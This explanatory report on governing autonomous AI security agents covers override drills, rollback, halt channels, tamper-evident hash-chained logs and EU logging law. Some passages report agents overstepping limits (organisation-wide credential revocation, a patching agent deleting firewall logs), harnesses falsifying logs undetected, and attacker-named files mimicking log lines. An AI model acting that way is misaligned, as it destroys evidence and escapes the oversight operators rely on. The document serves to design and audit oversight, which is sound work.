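A security operations centre (SOC) could estimate the probability that staff will cancel an agent's action in time from logs of how quickly they acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channel and confirmation that someone was on call. Suppose a SOC runs 50 unannounced drills by day and 50 by night, in which staff have five minutes to cancel the agent's attempt to isolate a machine. If they succeed in 48 of the daytime drills and 35 of the night-time ones, the estimates are 0.96 and 0.70. Supervision of the agent is then much weaker at night, although its permissions are the same.

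The paper's audit test requires the 95th percentile of override times to fall within the limit, so the night shift in this example would fail. A SOC with the same staff could pass if it left out the calls that nobody answered. Kang and colleagues also let the operator set the limit, and an operator who chose an hour instead of five minutes could make almost any shift look adequate.

### Due care, rollback and safe halt

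For agents that act alone, Kang and colleagues propose a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", a set of conditions by which an auditor could judge whether an organisation took due care. They say that it is not legal immunity. The organisation must meet all seven conditions:

1. It has declared the permitted set and the forbidden actions, with version numbers.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a time limit.
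3. Independent evaluators have tested the agent within its limits, through simulated attacks and in shadow mode.
4. Tamper-evident logs record the agent's inputs, software versions, commands and overrides.
5. Safety-critical updates go in by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff rehearse overrides, through more than one channel, and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

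Only the third condition concerns how well the agent performs. An agent that had never made a mistake would still fail to meet the conditions if its owners had not rehearsed a rollback that year.

These conditions translate into four engineering requirements: logging, human oversight, rollback and halt. Rollback is the most demanding. Every reversible action needs a rehearsed rollback, and every high-impact action needs a documented fallback that keeps the risk as low as possible. The playbook must list the action's dependencies, the order of restoration and how to check that the restoration worked. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new test succeeds.

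A qualified operator must be able to stop the agent through at least two independent channels, because a single channel could easily fail along with other systems. For example, if the stop button is behind a login page and the agent has just isolated the server that checks logins, nobody can press it. Stopping the agent must also reduce its authority without opening new routes for attackers.

Halting an agent only prevents further actions. Servers it has already isolated stay isolated until someone reconnects them, so a SOC that can halt its agent in ten seconds may still face hours of recovery. Halting the agent also removes a defence, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to test how their defence would continue when an AI tool fails or falls under an attacker's control.

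### The migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two imagined failures. The first is close to the file-server example: an agent with authority for reversible actions mistakes an approved bulk migration on a critical application server for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes a service principal, which is an account that software uses to log in. The quarantine disrupts a service that customers use. The auditor applies four tests:

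| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The action was in the permitted set or a valid extension of it | Fail: the limits took no account of the migration |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | Pass |
| Human intervention | Overrides are fast enough, and two people approved any action in the highest tier | Pass |
| Recovery | The SOC has rehearsed a rollback or a safe fallback | Pass |

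The review assigns most of the responsibility to the organisation that deployed the agent, for failing to connect it to information about planned changes. It also faults the supplier for the detector's sensitivity to drift in its data, and the infrastructure provider for its delivery of logs. As remedies, the agent drops to the advisory state whenever information about changes is missing, and needs two independent signs of ransomware before it acts. Under this framework, the agent also loses the authority to act alone if it keeps making the same mistake on one kind of critical server.

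A formula summarises how far the evidence points to the deploying organisation:

*L* = *α* × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + *β* × (1 − *P*(intervention)) + *γ* × (1 if a due-care condition failed).

*L* for the false isolation is 1.04 when all three weights are set to 1, the intervention probability is 0.96 and no condition has failed. With the night shift's intervention probability of 0.70, it would be 1.30. The formula leaves out the size of the outage, and Kang and colleagues say that it does not calculate damages.

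These results are illustrations, not measurements from a working SOC. Kang and colleagues chose the facts of each scenario and applied their own tests to them. Rollback passes because the scenario assumes it was rehearsed. The exercise shows that the framework can sort a failure into categories, but provides no evidence that a SOC using it would have fewer outages.

The pass on the human-intervention test is also open to challenge. The audit treats the whole response as reversible, but the paper's example of a high-impact action is freezing a service principal on a critical workload. If the auditor classified the response as high-impact, the test would require a record that two people had approved it, and the scenario mentions no such record. The result therefore depends on how the auditor classifies the action as well as on the tests.

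The second scenario is worse. Maintenance has caused some clocks to drift, and many login codes depend on accurate clocks. An agent sees the resulting burst of failed logins, mistakes it for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. The agent fails on limits, and also on human intervention because the case reached a person only after the lockout. Kang and colleagues respond by removing organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default powers. Two people would have to approve this, and the agent could meanwhile slow login attempts or ask for extra proof of identity.

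An attacker might also deliberately provoke a lockout. The SANS Institute has warned that attackers could, in certain conditions, use a Microsoft automated containment feature to disable all of an organisation's user accounts (CSO Online, 2026). A cap on the number of accounts the agent may disable would reduce the damage whether an error or an attacker caused the lockout. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents for running large networks, combines such caps with mandatory rollback and lets the agents' authority grow within those limits as they prove reliable.

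### When a limit blocks the right response

Limits on the agent can also help attackers. Under the example limits for a large company, the agent may not isolate a customer-facing server by itself, and its permitted times exclude migrations. An intruder who begins encrypting such a server during a migration can therefore continue until two people are found to approve isolating it. An intruder who cuts off the agent's access to the change calendar might leave it able only to give advice.

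Kang and colleagues propose a conditional extension, a rule written beforehand that temporarily widens what the agent may do when certain facts hold. In their example, the agent may isolate a production server that is normally off limits if there is a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (a recent check that software is genuine and unaltered).

This helps against real ransomware, but it also makes safety depend on the agent's judgement again when the potential damage is greatest, which is the problem the limits were meant to solve. Mass file-renaming looks like a strong sign of ransomware, but it can also happen during a migration, while the agent's software could be genuine. An extension triggered by mass renaming and genuine software could therefore permit exactly the false isolation in the first scenario.

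Requiring two signs of ransomware reduces the risk if the signs are independent. Mass renaming and heavy disk activity are not, because a migration produces both. Mass renaming and an attempt to destroy the backups would be a much better pair. Suppose one migration in ten triggers the first sign and one in ten triggers the second. If the signs are independent, one in a hundred triggers both, but if they always occur together, one in ten does.

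Ghanem answers the objection about speed by moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions that the agent may take at machine speed because the organisation can reverse them soon enough. Other actions require approval, and the agent cannot take those that are too urgent to wait for it. Ghanem sets the maximum autonomy for each action by five criteria: how serious an error would be, how easily staff could reverse the action, how urgent it is, whether it can be checked independently, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. The agent's past success is not one of the criteria. For example, an agent may isolate a production machine without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and the SOC has tested it.

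The proposal is conceptual, reports no new experiment, and leaves each organisation to define "low" and "high". Drawing such boundaries so that they prevent cascading or irreversible failures is an open problem in autonomous incident response, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Microsoft Defender already uses limits of this kind. Its automatic isolation currently applies only to workstations and ends after a set time, and staff can release a machine earlier. For critical servers, such as those that check passwords, Microsoft offers narrower containment that blocks the attacker's activity while the server keeps running. Customers can exempt particular machines and accounts, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken protection.

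Microsoft also relies on confidence. It says it keeps the precision of containment at 99% or higher, which would mean at most ten wrong actions in a thousand. On workstations, ten mistakes that staff can quickly undo may be acceptable. In a case Microsoft describes at the company QNET, Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert. It spent 102 of those seconds correlating evidence and deciding. Microsoft argues that waiting for a human could have given the attacker time to steal credentials. This is one success chosen by the vendor, but it shows that limited authority can be enough to stop an attack early.

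### What a rollback can restore

The case for limits relies heavily on the word "reversible". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever performs the rollback must already have the authority to write that state back. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

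Isolating the file server can meet the first two requirements, since the SOC can save the network settings and keep permission to restore them. It fails the third if a customer has already gone elsewhere. Backups don't help with actions that disclose information, such as an automatic email telling clients about a breach that never happened.

Restoration can also cause damage. In 48 trials, Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. When a colleague had changed the file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the colleague's work. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. On the file server, restoring a snapshot from before the renaming would undo the migration and delete whatever staff had saved since. The Australian Signals Directorate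 therefore wants a human to approve data rollbacks and system restorations. Reconnecting the server is a much safer rollback because it doesn't change the files.

People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft register of 536 tools that AI agents use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the register. In 67 of the other 73 cases, the review rated the tool's actions as harder to undo than the register had. The tools are general-purpose, and a single reviewer who is also an author is weak evidence. But the disagreements run mostly in one direction, which suggests that a SOC may well be too optimistic when it lists its own "reversible" actions.

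Rollback also seems to be rare in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, finds that it is the rarest capability in the systems covered, and that undoing external effects is rarer still. *SENTINEL-RL* is more encouraging because its agent must write a reversal script for every action it proposes, and an analyst can run that script with one click. Before containment, the system also tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server. The simulation can catch such a mistake only if the copy includes other machines' dependence on that server.

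Rehearsing a rollback can change the decision about whether to act, because it lowers the cost of a wrong isolation, which is *C* in the earlier threshold of *C* / (*C* + *D*). Suppose an outage costs 10,000 dollars a minute and staff take 15 minutes to notice a mistake. *C* is 1.95 million dollars if an unrehearsed rollback takes three hours, but 200,000 dollars if a rehearsed one takes five minutes. If waiting would cost 500,000 dollars (*D*), rehearsal lowers the threshold from 80% to 29%. It is then reasonable to act on much weaker evidence, even though the agent is no more accurate.

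If isolation expires automatically after 30 minutes, a machine quarantined by mistake won't stay cut off all night, even if nobody notices the error. But an infected machine also gets its network connection back if no one has answered the alert by then. Automatic expiry therefore suits machines on which a long outage would do more harm than a reconnected intruder, or SOCs that can rely on someone checking the alert in time.

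### Approval without time or information

In the first SecODD scenario, the system passes the human-intervention test, but the customers still lose their service. Someone could have cancelled the isolation within the limit, but had no reason to without knowing about the migration. A high intervention probability means that a qualified person can act in time, but that person may still not know what to do.

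Kang and colleagues partly address this by requiring the operator's screen to show the proposed action, the assets it affects, the agent's uncertainty, the likely consequences and whether a rollback is available. For the file server, the most useful addition would be the change calendar. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary of the renaming is missing the same information as the agent and will probably reach the same wrong answer.

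Approval can be meaningless when there is too little time, even if the information is good. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If ransomware will encrypt the important files in four minutes and a proper check takes ten, any approval given in time is a guess. The SOC must then either authorise the action in advance, within limits, or not allow the agent to take it, because adding an approver would only make the arrangement look safer.

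Where there is time for review, Ghanem proposes ways to check that the review is real. Reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and should record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Managers should plant known errors, count how many the reviewers catch, and compare the number of refusals with the agent's error rate. For example, if an agent is wrong in 5% of its requests, an analyst who approves 200 in a row has almost certainly approved some bad ones, because the chance that all 200 were correct is about 1 in 28,500, assuming that the errors are independent.

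People can also start to approve requests routinely as the number of requests grows. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions inside a well-designed envelope would catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Ghanem describes what would refute this prediction but has not yet run the experiment. An audit finds errors after the agent has acted, so this approach depends on the rollback working.

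## Logs and audit as the basis for trust

Auditing an agent's actions works only if the auditor can rely on the records. If the agent wrote them and its operator can edit them, the auditor is taking the word of the parties under audit. Some specialists therefore want trust to rest on records that people other than the operator and the vendor can check. Such records let outsiders establish what happened and who was responsible, which gives the operator and the vendor a reason to be careful, although it doesn't improve the agent's judgement.

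### Visibility and answerability

For AI agents, the proposal goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, why and how. *Visibility into AI Agents* assesses three ways to get this information. Identifiers show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring flags bad behaviour as it happens, and activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace a harm to its source. Both the organisation running the agent and the providers of its tools would keep logs. For the agent that isolates servers, the SOC's log would hold the evidence behind the decision, and the log of the tool that disconnects machines would confirm the isolation. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study, not for immediate adoption.

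Checkable logs can also protect people from unfair blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, traces the idea to PeerReview, an older system in which computers sign all their messages and record them in tamper-evident logs that witnesses audit. The witnesses can link a detected fault to the machine that caused it, and a machine that behaved correctly can always refute a false accusation. Similarly, if an analyst is accused of ignoring an agent's request for approval, a log outside her employer's control could show that the request never reached her.

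By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether to keep logs to whether outsiders could believe them. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, puts the auditor's question as "can I believe this one without believing you". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which an operator's claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

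The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test, but "A person approved every isolation of a critical server in March, as version 3 of our policy requires" could pass if the SOC also named the records and the rule. An auditor could disprove this second claim by finding one isolation with no matching approval, provided the approval log was known to be complete. To support it, the auditor would have to match every isolation to an approval. If the SOC had lost part of the approval log, the auditor might have to call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. Proving that an agent broke a rule once is therefore much easier than proving that it never did.

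Accountability works slowly and only on people, so a log won't stop an agent from isolating a healthy server. The log helps later, when a vendor fixes a fault or a SOC changes a permission because someone outside could discover the problem. That requires an outsider who reads the records and has some power to act on them.

### What a security agent's log should hold

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that records eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which policies applied, who approved it, what command ran, what changed, what information the agent used, which software versions were running and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. A security agent's log needs all of this and the original alert. An entry for the file server might look like this, with invented details:

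| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, written at 02:07:34 |
| Alert and context | One process renamed 4,120 files on server FS-07 in 60 seconds; FS-07 is an ordinary server |
| Versions | Model build 7.2, prompt 14, response policy 3, detection rule 22 |
| Tool calls and raw responses | Process lookup: "signed, installed yesterday". Change calendar: "access denied" |
| Proposed action | Isolate FS-07 for 30 minutes; stated probability of ransomware 85% |
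| Policy check | Allowed, because the server is ordinary and the action is reversible |
| Approval | None for this isolation; the head of the SOC approved this class of action on 2 March |
| Command | Isolate FS-07, block all connections except the management channel, expire at 02:37 |
| Effect | Isolation confirmed at 02:07:33; 212 user sessions ended |
| Override | None when written |
| Previous hash | 3f9a |

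The words "access denied" in the raw response are the most useful here because they show that the agent had no way to find out whether a migration was planned. The agent might have reported in its own summary that it found no sign of one, which would be true but misleading.

The log must also include the exact details of each command. Zhao examines AIMS, a draft identity standard for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and finds that its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email. A security log that met only this minimum could show that the agent isolated a server without showing which one.

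Approvals need to be logged with the same precision. If an analyst clicks "approve" in the agent's own chat window, the log shows only that the window registered a click from her account. Zhao wants a separate system to record the approval and tie it to the exact action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even good records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor oversight. A SOC could partly address this by recording what the approval screen showed the analyst and who was on duty.

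An override usually comes later, so it gets its own entry. If an administrator reconnects FS-07 at 02:31, the new entry records the administrator's name, the time and the reason, and refers to entry 48,213. The original entry stays unchanged, even if the agent was wrong.

Specialists differ on whether logs should include the model's written reasoning. Chan and colleagues list it as something a log could include. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. These concerns are separate from how much the text would help explain a failure.

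Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of a plain text log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than the plain text log.

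### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function, *H*, turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*).

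Suppose the employee who forgot to give the agent access to the change calendar later edits entry 48,213, replacing "access denied" with "no changes planned". The agent now appears to have checked the calendar, and whoever maintains the calendar appears to be at fault. The edit changes the hash of that entry and of every entry after it. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, while real ones commonly have 64.

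| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | Duplicate alert closed | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 48,213 | FS-07 isolated | b27c | 90d1 |
| 48,214 | FS-07 reconnected | 5e08 | c4a6 |
| 48,215 | New alert opened | d713 | 18ef |

If the employee edits only entry 48,213, the chain breaks, because entry 48,214 still contains b27c as its previous hash while the edited entry hashes to 90d1. But an employee who can write to the whole log can also recompute the later hashes, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. Only someone who kept a copy of d713 elsewhere can then detect the fraud.

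An outside party, such as an auditor or insurer, must therefore receive recent hashes at regular intervals. It doesn't need the log entries themselves, so the SOC reveals nothing about its network.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, assuming a careless attacker who left the later hashes unchanged. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. With hashes stored outside the log, the verifier caught every case.

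Entries written since the last outside copy remain unprotected. If the SOC sends a hash after every 100 entries and the agent writes one entry a second, an intruder who takes over the agent's machine could rewrite up to 100 seconds of the log. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took less time than that, so those entries could cover the whole beginning of an attack. A SOC could reduce the gap by sending a hash immediately after every containment action, since these are much rarer than routine lookups.

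The prototype publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, for a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. If they have agreed on one, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler and cheaper. Most companies could name an auditor in the contract before they switch the agent on, so an ordinary SOC probably doesn't need a blockchain. It does need an outside party because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log on the operator's own systems can provide evidence of tampering but still leaves everyone trusting the operator.

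### Cheaper checks with trees

To check a single entry in a simple hash chain, an auditor must recompute every hash from that entry to the next hash stored outside the log. This is slow in a large log, and because the auditor needs all the entries in between, it exposes many records unrelated to the incident.

In 2009 Crosby and Wallach described a tree-structured log that avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single "root" hash covers the whole log. In a log of eight entries, an auditor who wants to check entry 5 needs only three other hashes: the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The auditor computes the root from these and entry 5, then compares it with the copy held outside.

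Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the check, so checking a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording the actions of agents on a computer, Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events requires only 3 KB of proof. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can also confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already does this for billions of them.

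### False and missing entries

None of this mathematics shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every event. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with coding agents, whose logs usually come from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. They gave one harness a hash-chained log and made the harness falsify it. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

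Gaps in logs also arise by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply in which the model makes several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made and gave no sign that anything was missing.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best separated altered from genuine records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The alterations were meant to be hard to spot, so cruder ones might be easier to detect. A more effective method was to keep a second record, outside the harness, of the traffic between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64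 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework's own software.

In a SOC, the log kept by the tool that isolates machines and a ticketing system that records approvals could each serve well as a second writer. If an isolation is in the tool's log but not in the agent's, that suggests an omission in the agent's log. An isolation that appears only in the agent's log either failed or never happened. The comparison should cover every isolation, because Kang and colleagues' audit accepts 95% of the required records, and the missing 5% could include an isolation that nobody approved.

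The agent also needs its own login account. In an example from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. Because people also use the account, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth. An auditor would have the same problem if administrators isolated servers through a cyber-defence agent's account.

### Protecting the log from the agent and from intruders

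An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence of its mistakes, even unintentionally, as the patching agent in the Five Eyes guidance did when it deleted firewall logs. A separate recorder should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete entries. The prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues intercepts each tool call before it reaches the tool. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the tool. An agent that also has an administrator's password for the firewall could change the rules without being recorded.

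Intruders have strong reasons to attack the log too. Once an intruder controls the machine that writes it, nobody can trust new entries, although investigators can still check entries whose hashes had already been sent to another machine. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, warn that content written by an attacker can also distort an agent's logs. Security agents are especially exposed because they constantly process such content, in file names, email subjects and web requests. An intruder might name a file "isolation cancelled by administrator" so that it looks like a line of the log. Keeping outside text in its own marked field makes this trick less likely to work.

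An intruder could also cut the connection between the agent and its log. If the agent stops work when this happens, the intruder has disabled a defence, but if it carries on, there may be no reliable record of what it did. One reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep isolating laptops, storing log entries locally until the connection returns, but to require a person's approval before it isolates a server.

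### Sensitive data, storage and retention

A complete security log is dangerous if it leaks. It contains users' names and habits, a detailed picture of the network and, if nobody filters them out, passwords and access tokens. Chan and colleagues note that records of what an agent did may amount to records of the person it worked for, and that European data-protection law (the GDPR) may treat them as personal data. They suggest limiting how many records each outsider receives and how detailed those records are. A regulator who wants to know how often an agent isolates healthy servers needs only totals, while an investigator may need every entry from one night.

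Encryption can enforce some of these restrictions. In the prototype, each entry's contents have their own key, so an operator can open three entries out of a thousand to an auditor and keep the rest secret. The protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the master key for a whole batch, because that key opens every entry in it. Destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable but leaves the hashes intact, which helps when the law requires an organisation to erase personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR.

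Tamper evidence adds little storage or delay. The full system used 512 bytes per entry, against 272 for a plain log, and added about 48 microseconds. An agent that handles 5,000 alerts a day and writes 20 entries for each would produce about 19 gigabytes a year. Raw responses take up much more space, and if they averaged 20 kilobytes per entry, they would add about 730 gigabytes a year.

A SOC may therefore want to delete raw responses sooner than the log entries that refer to them. The hash of a deleted response can still confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it cannot restore the response. If the SOC had deleted the calendar's "access denied" response, an investigator would have only the agent's summary.

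Slow intrusions are a reason to keep all logs longer. Espionage groups often go unnoticed for months, so an investigation may start long after the agent dismissed the first sign of an intruder. Chan and colleagues add that some logs may have to be kept even after the owner replaces the agent, since the harm can still appear later.

### What law and standards require

The best-known legal requirement for logging is *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, which says high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and it does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months,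 according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance note from the company BAUER GROUP.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

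Most security agents will probably remain outside the high-risk class even then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for critical infrastructure AI to be high-risk. The AI must be a "safety component", it must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its user must be an officially designated critical entity. *Recital 55* (ai-act-law.eu), which explains this category, excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

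The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that recital 55 limits the exclusion to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, a cybersecurity component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A security agent built into a hospital's infusion pumps might qualify if a wrong isolation could stop the pumps and the pumps also need an outside safety assessment. An agent in the hospital's SOC that isolates an office file server almost certainly would not qualify.

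Agents used by power companies may be harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid as an example that is not high-risk, but the system in that example alerts staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that could isolate a grid-control server would differ on both counts. Its purpose might still be purely cybersecurity, which favours excluding it from the high-risk category, but the example is too different to confirm this.

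Technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but it is a working draft that binds only those who choose to implement it. *AUDITA* describes a separate IETF draft that specifies hash-chained records for agents and maps them to Article 12. The draft provides for only one writer, so by itself it would not detect the false entries in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

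The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two related drafts, but neither is a logging standard for agents. AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers documentation of datasets and models. It leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place for an agent's approval rules. AI 200-2, from August, covers evaluation.

For now, a SOC that wants a log outsiders can check will mostly have to get it by contract. When a product is said to have "tamper-proof logs", Zhao advises buyers to ask which record the agent does not write and whether an auditor they choose can get it.

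## How much a clean record proves

A log that outsiders can check lets a SOC count its agent's mistakes. If the count is zero after 300 isolations, mistakes are probably uncommon. But the SOC needs to know whether the 301st isolation will be correct, and that one may involve a new kind of attack or a changed network.

### The rule of three

Let *q* be the probability that an isolation cuts off a healthy server, and assume that *q* is constant and the isolations are independent. The chance of *n* isolations in a row without a mistake is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has about 1 chance in 430 of completing 300 isolations without a mistake. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance is 22%, so 300 clean isolations cannot rule out an error rate of 0.5%.

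The usual summary is the 95% upper bound, the error rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Isolations without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 20 a week |
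|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 2 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 29 years |

One mistake in 300 isolations raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent would need about 170 more clean isolations to bring it back to 1%. The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would estimate the chance of a mistake on the next isolation as 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.3% after 300 clean ones.

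A short clean record can prove little. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) modelled a large company's network on Google's published infrastructure and put a language model at the end of the detection process. In the first three simulated networks, the model determined whether 25 detected attacks reached an analyst, and all 25 did. In three new networks, its decisions hid 4 attacks out of 23. The first result was consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%, but the rate in the second test was 17%. If both sets of networks were equally hard, all four misses would fall in the second set about one time in 22, so the first result may have been luck or the new networks may have been harder.

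The more a mistake costs, the longer the record needs to be. For the critical server in the earlier example, immediate isolation was worthwhile if the agent was right at least 80% of the time, and about 15 clean isolations would be enough to show that. If a wrong isolation cost 500 million dollars instead of 2 million, the agent could be wrong only 0.1% of the time, and the SOC would need 3,000 clean isolations. Even 15 would take seven and a half years to collect if attackers hit the critical servers twice a year and the agent isolated only infected machines.

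### When attacks are rare

So far, "error rate" has meant the share of isolations that are wrong. Vendors and researchers often report a different figure, the share of harmless events that a system treats as attacks. The two can differ greatly when attacks are rare, as Axelsson pointed out for intrusion detection in 2000.

Suppose a network produces 10,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events:

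| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, about 9%, are real. An agent that isolated a machine on every alarm would disconnect about 100 healthy machines a day, even though its detector is right 99% of the time. Catching every attack would barely raise that 9% share. For half the alarms to be real, the SOC would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%.

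Test results can mislead for the same reason, because tests usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real work does. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of the 319 harmless cases, so about 84% of its alarms were real. If only one case in a hundred were an attack and the agent's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

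When attacks are rare, a system can miss many of them and still be right about nearly every alert it dismisses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of having GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The methods ranged from a single quick pass to repeated self-checking. The best one classified about 93% of all alerts correctly but dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. If only 10 in 10,000 alerts had come from attacks, a method that missed four of them would still have had about 99.96% of its dismissals correct.

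Tsegai and colleagues also found a flaw that this arithmetic hides. When the model's searches returned no records, it usually treated the alert as harmless, although an empty result may only mean that it searched in the wrong place. Across the five methods, it closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after finding nothing. A manager reviewing those closures would see that 82% were correct, and on a network with fewer attacks the record would look almost perfect.

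### Mistakes that nobody counts

The security operations centre (SOC) soon learns when the agent cuts off a healthy server, because users complain. A dismissed attack draws no complaints until the damage appears, and perhaps not even then. An agent that never isolated anything would have no mistaken isolations on its record, so a clean record of isolations doesn't show that an agent catches attacks.

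The number of alerts an agent closes is an especially poor measure of its quality. In Canale's simulation, language models closed about 90% of the false alarms they received, but they also left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks with no alert. Canale could count these cases only because the simulator recorded which events belonged to attacks.

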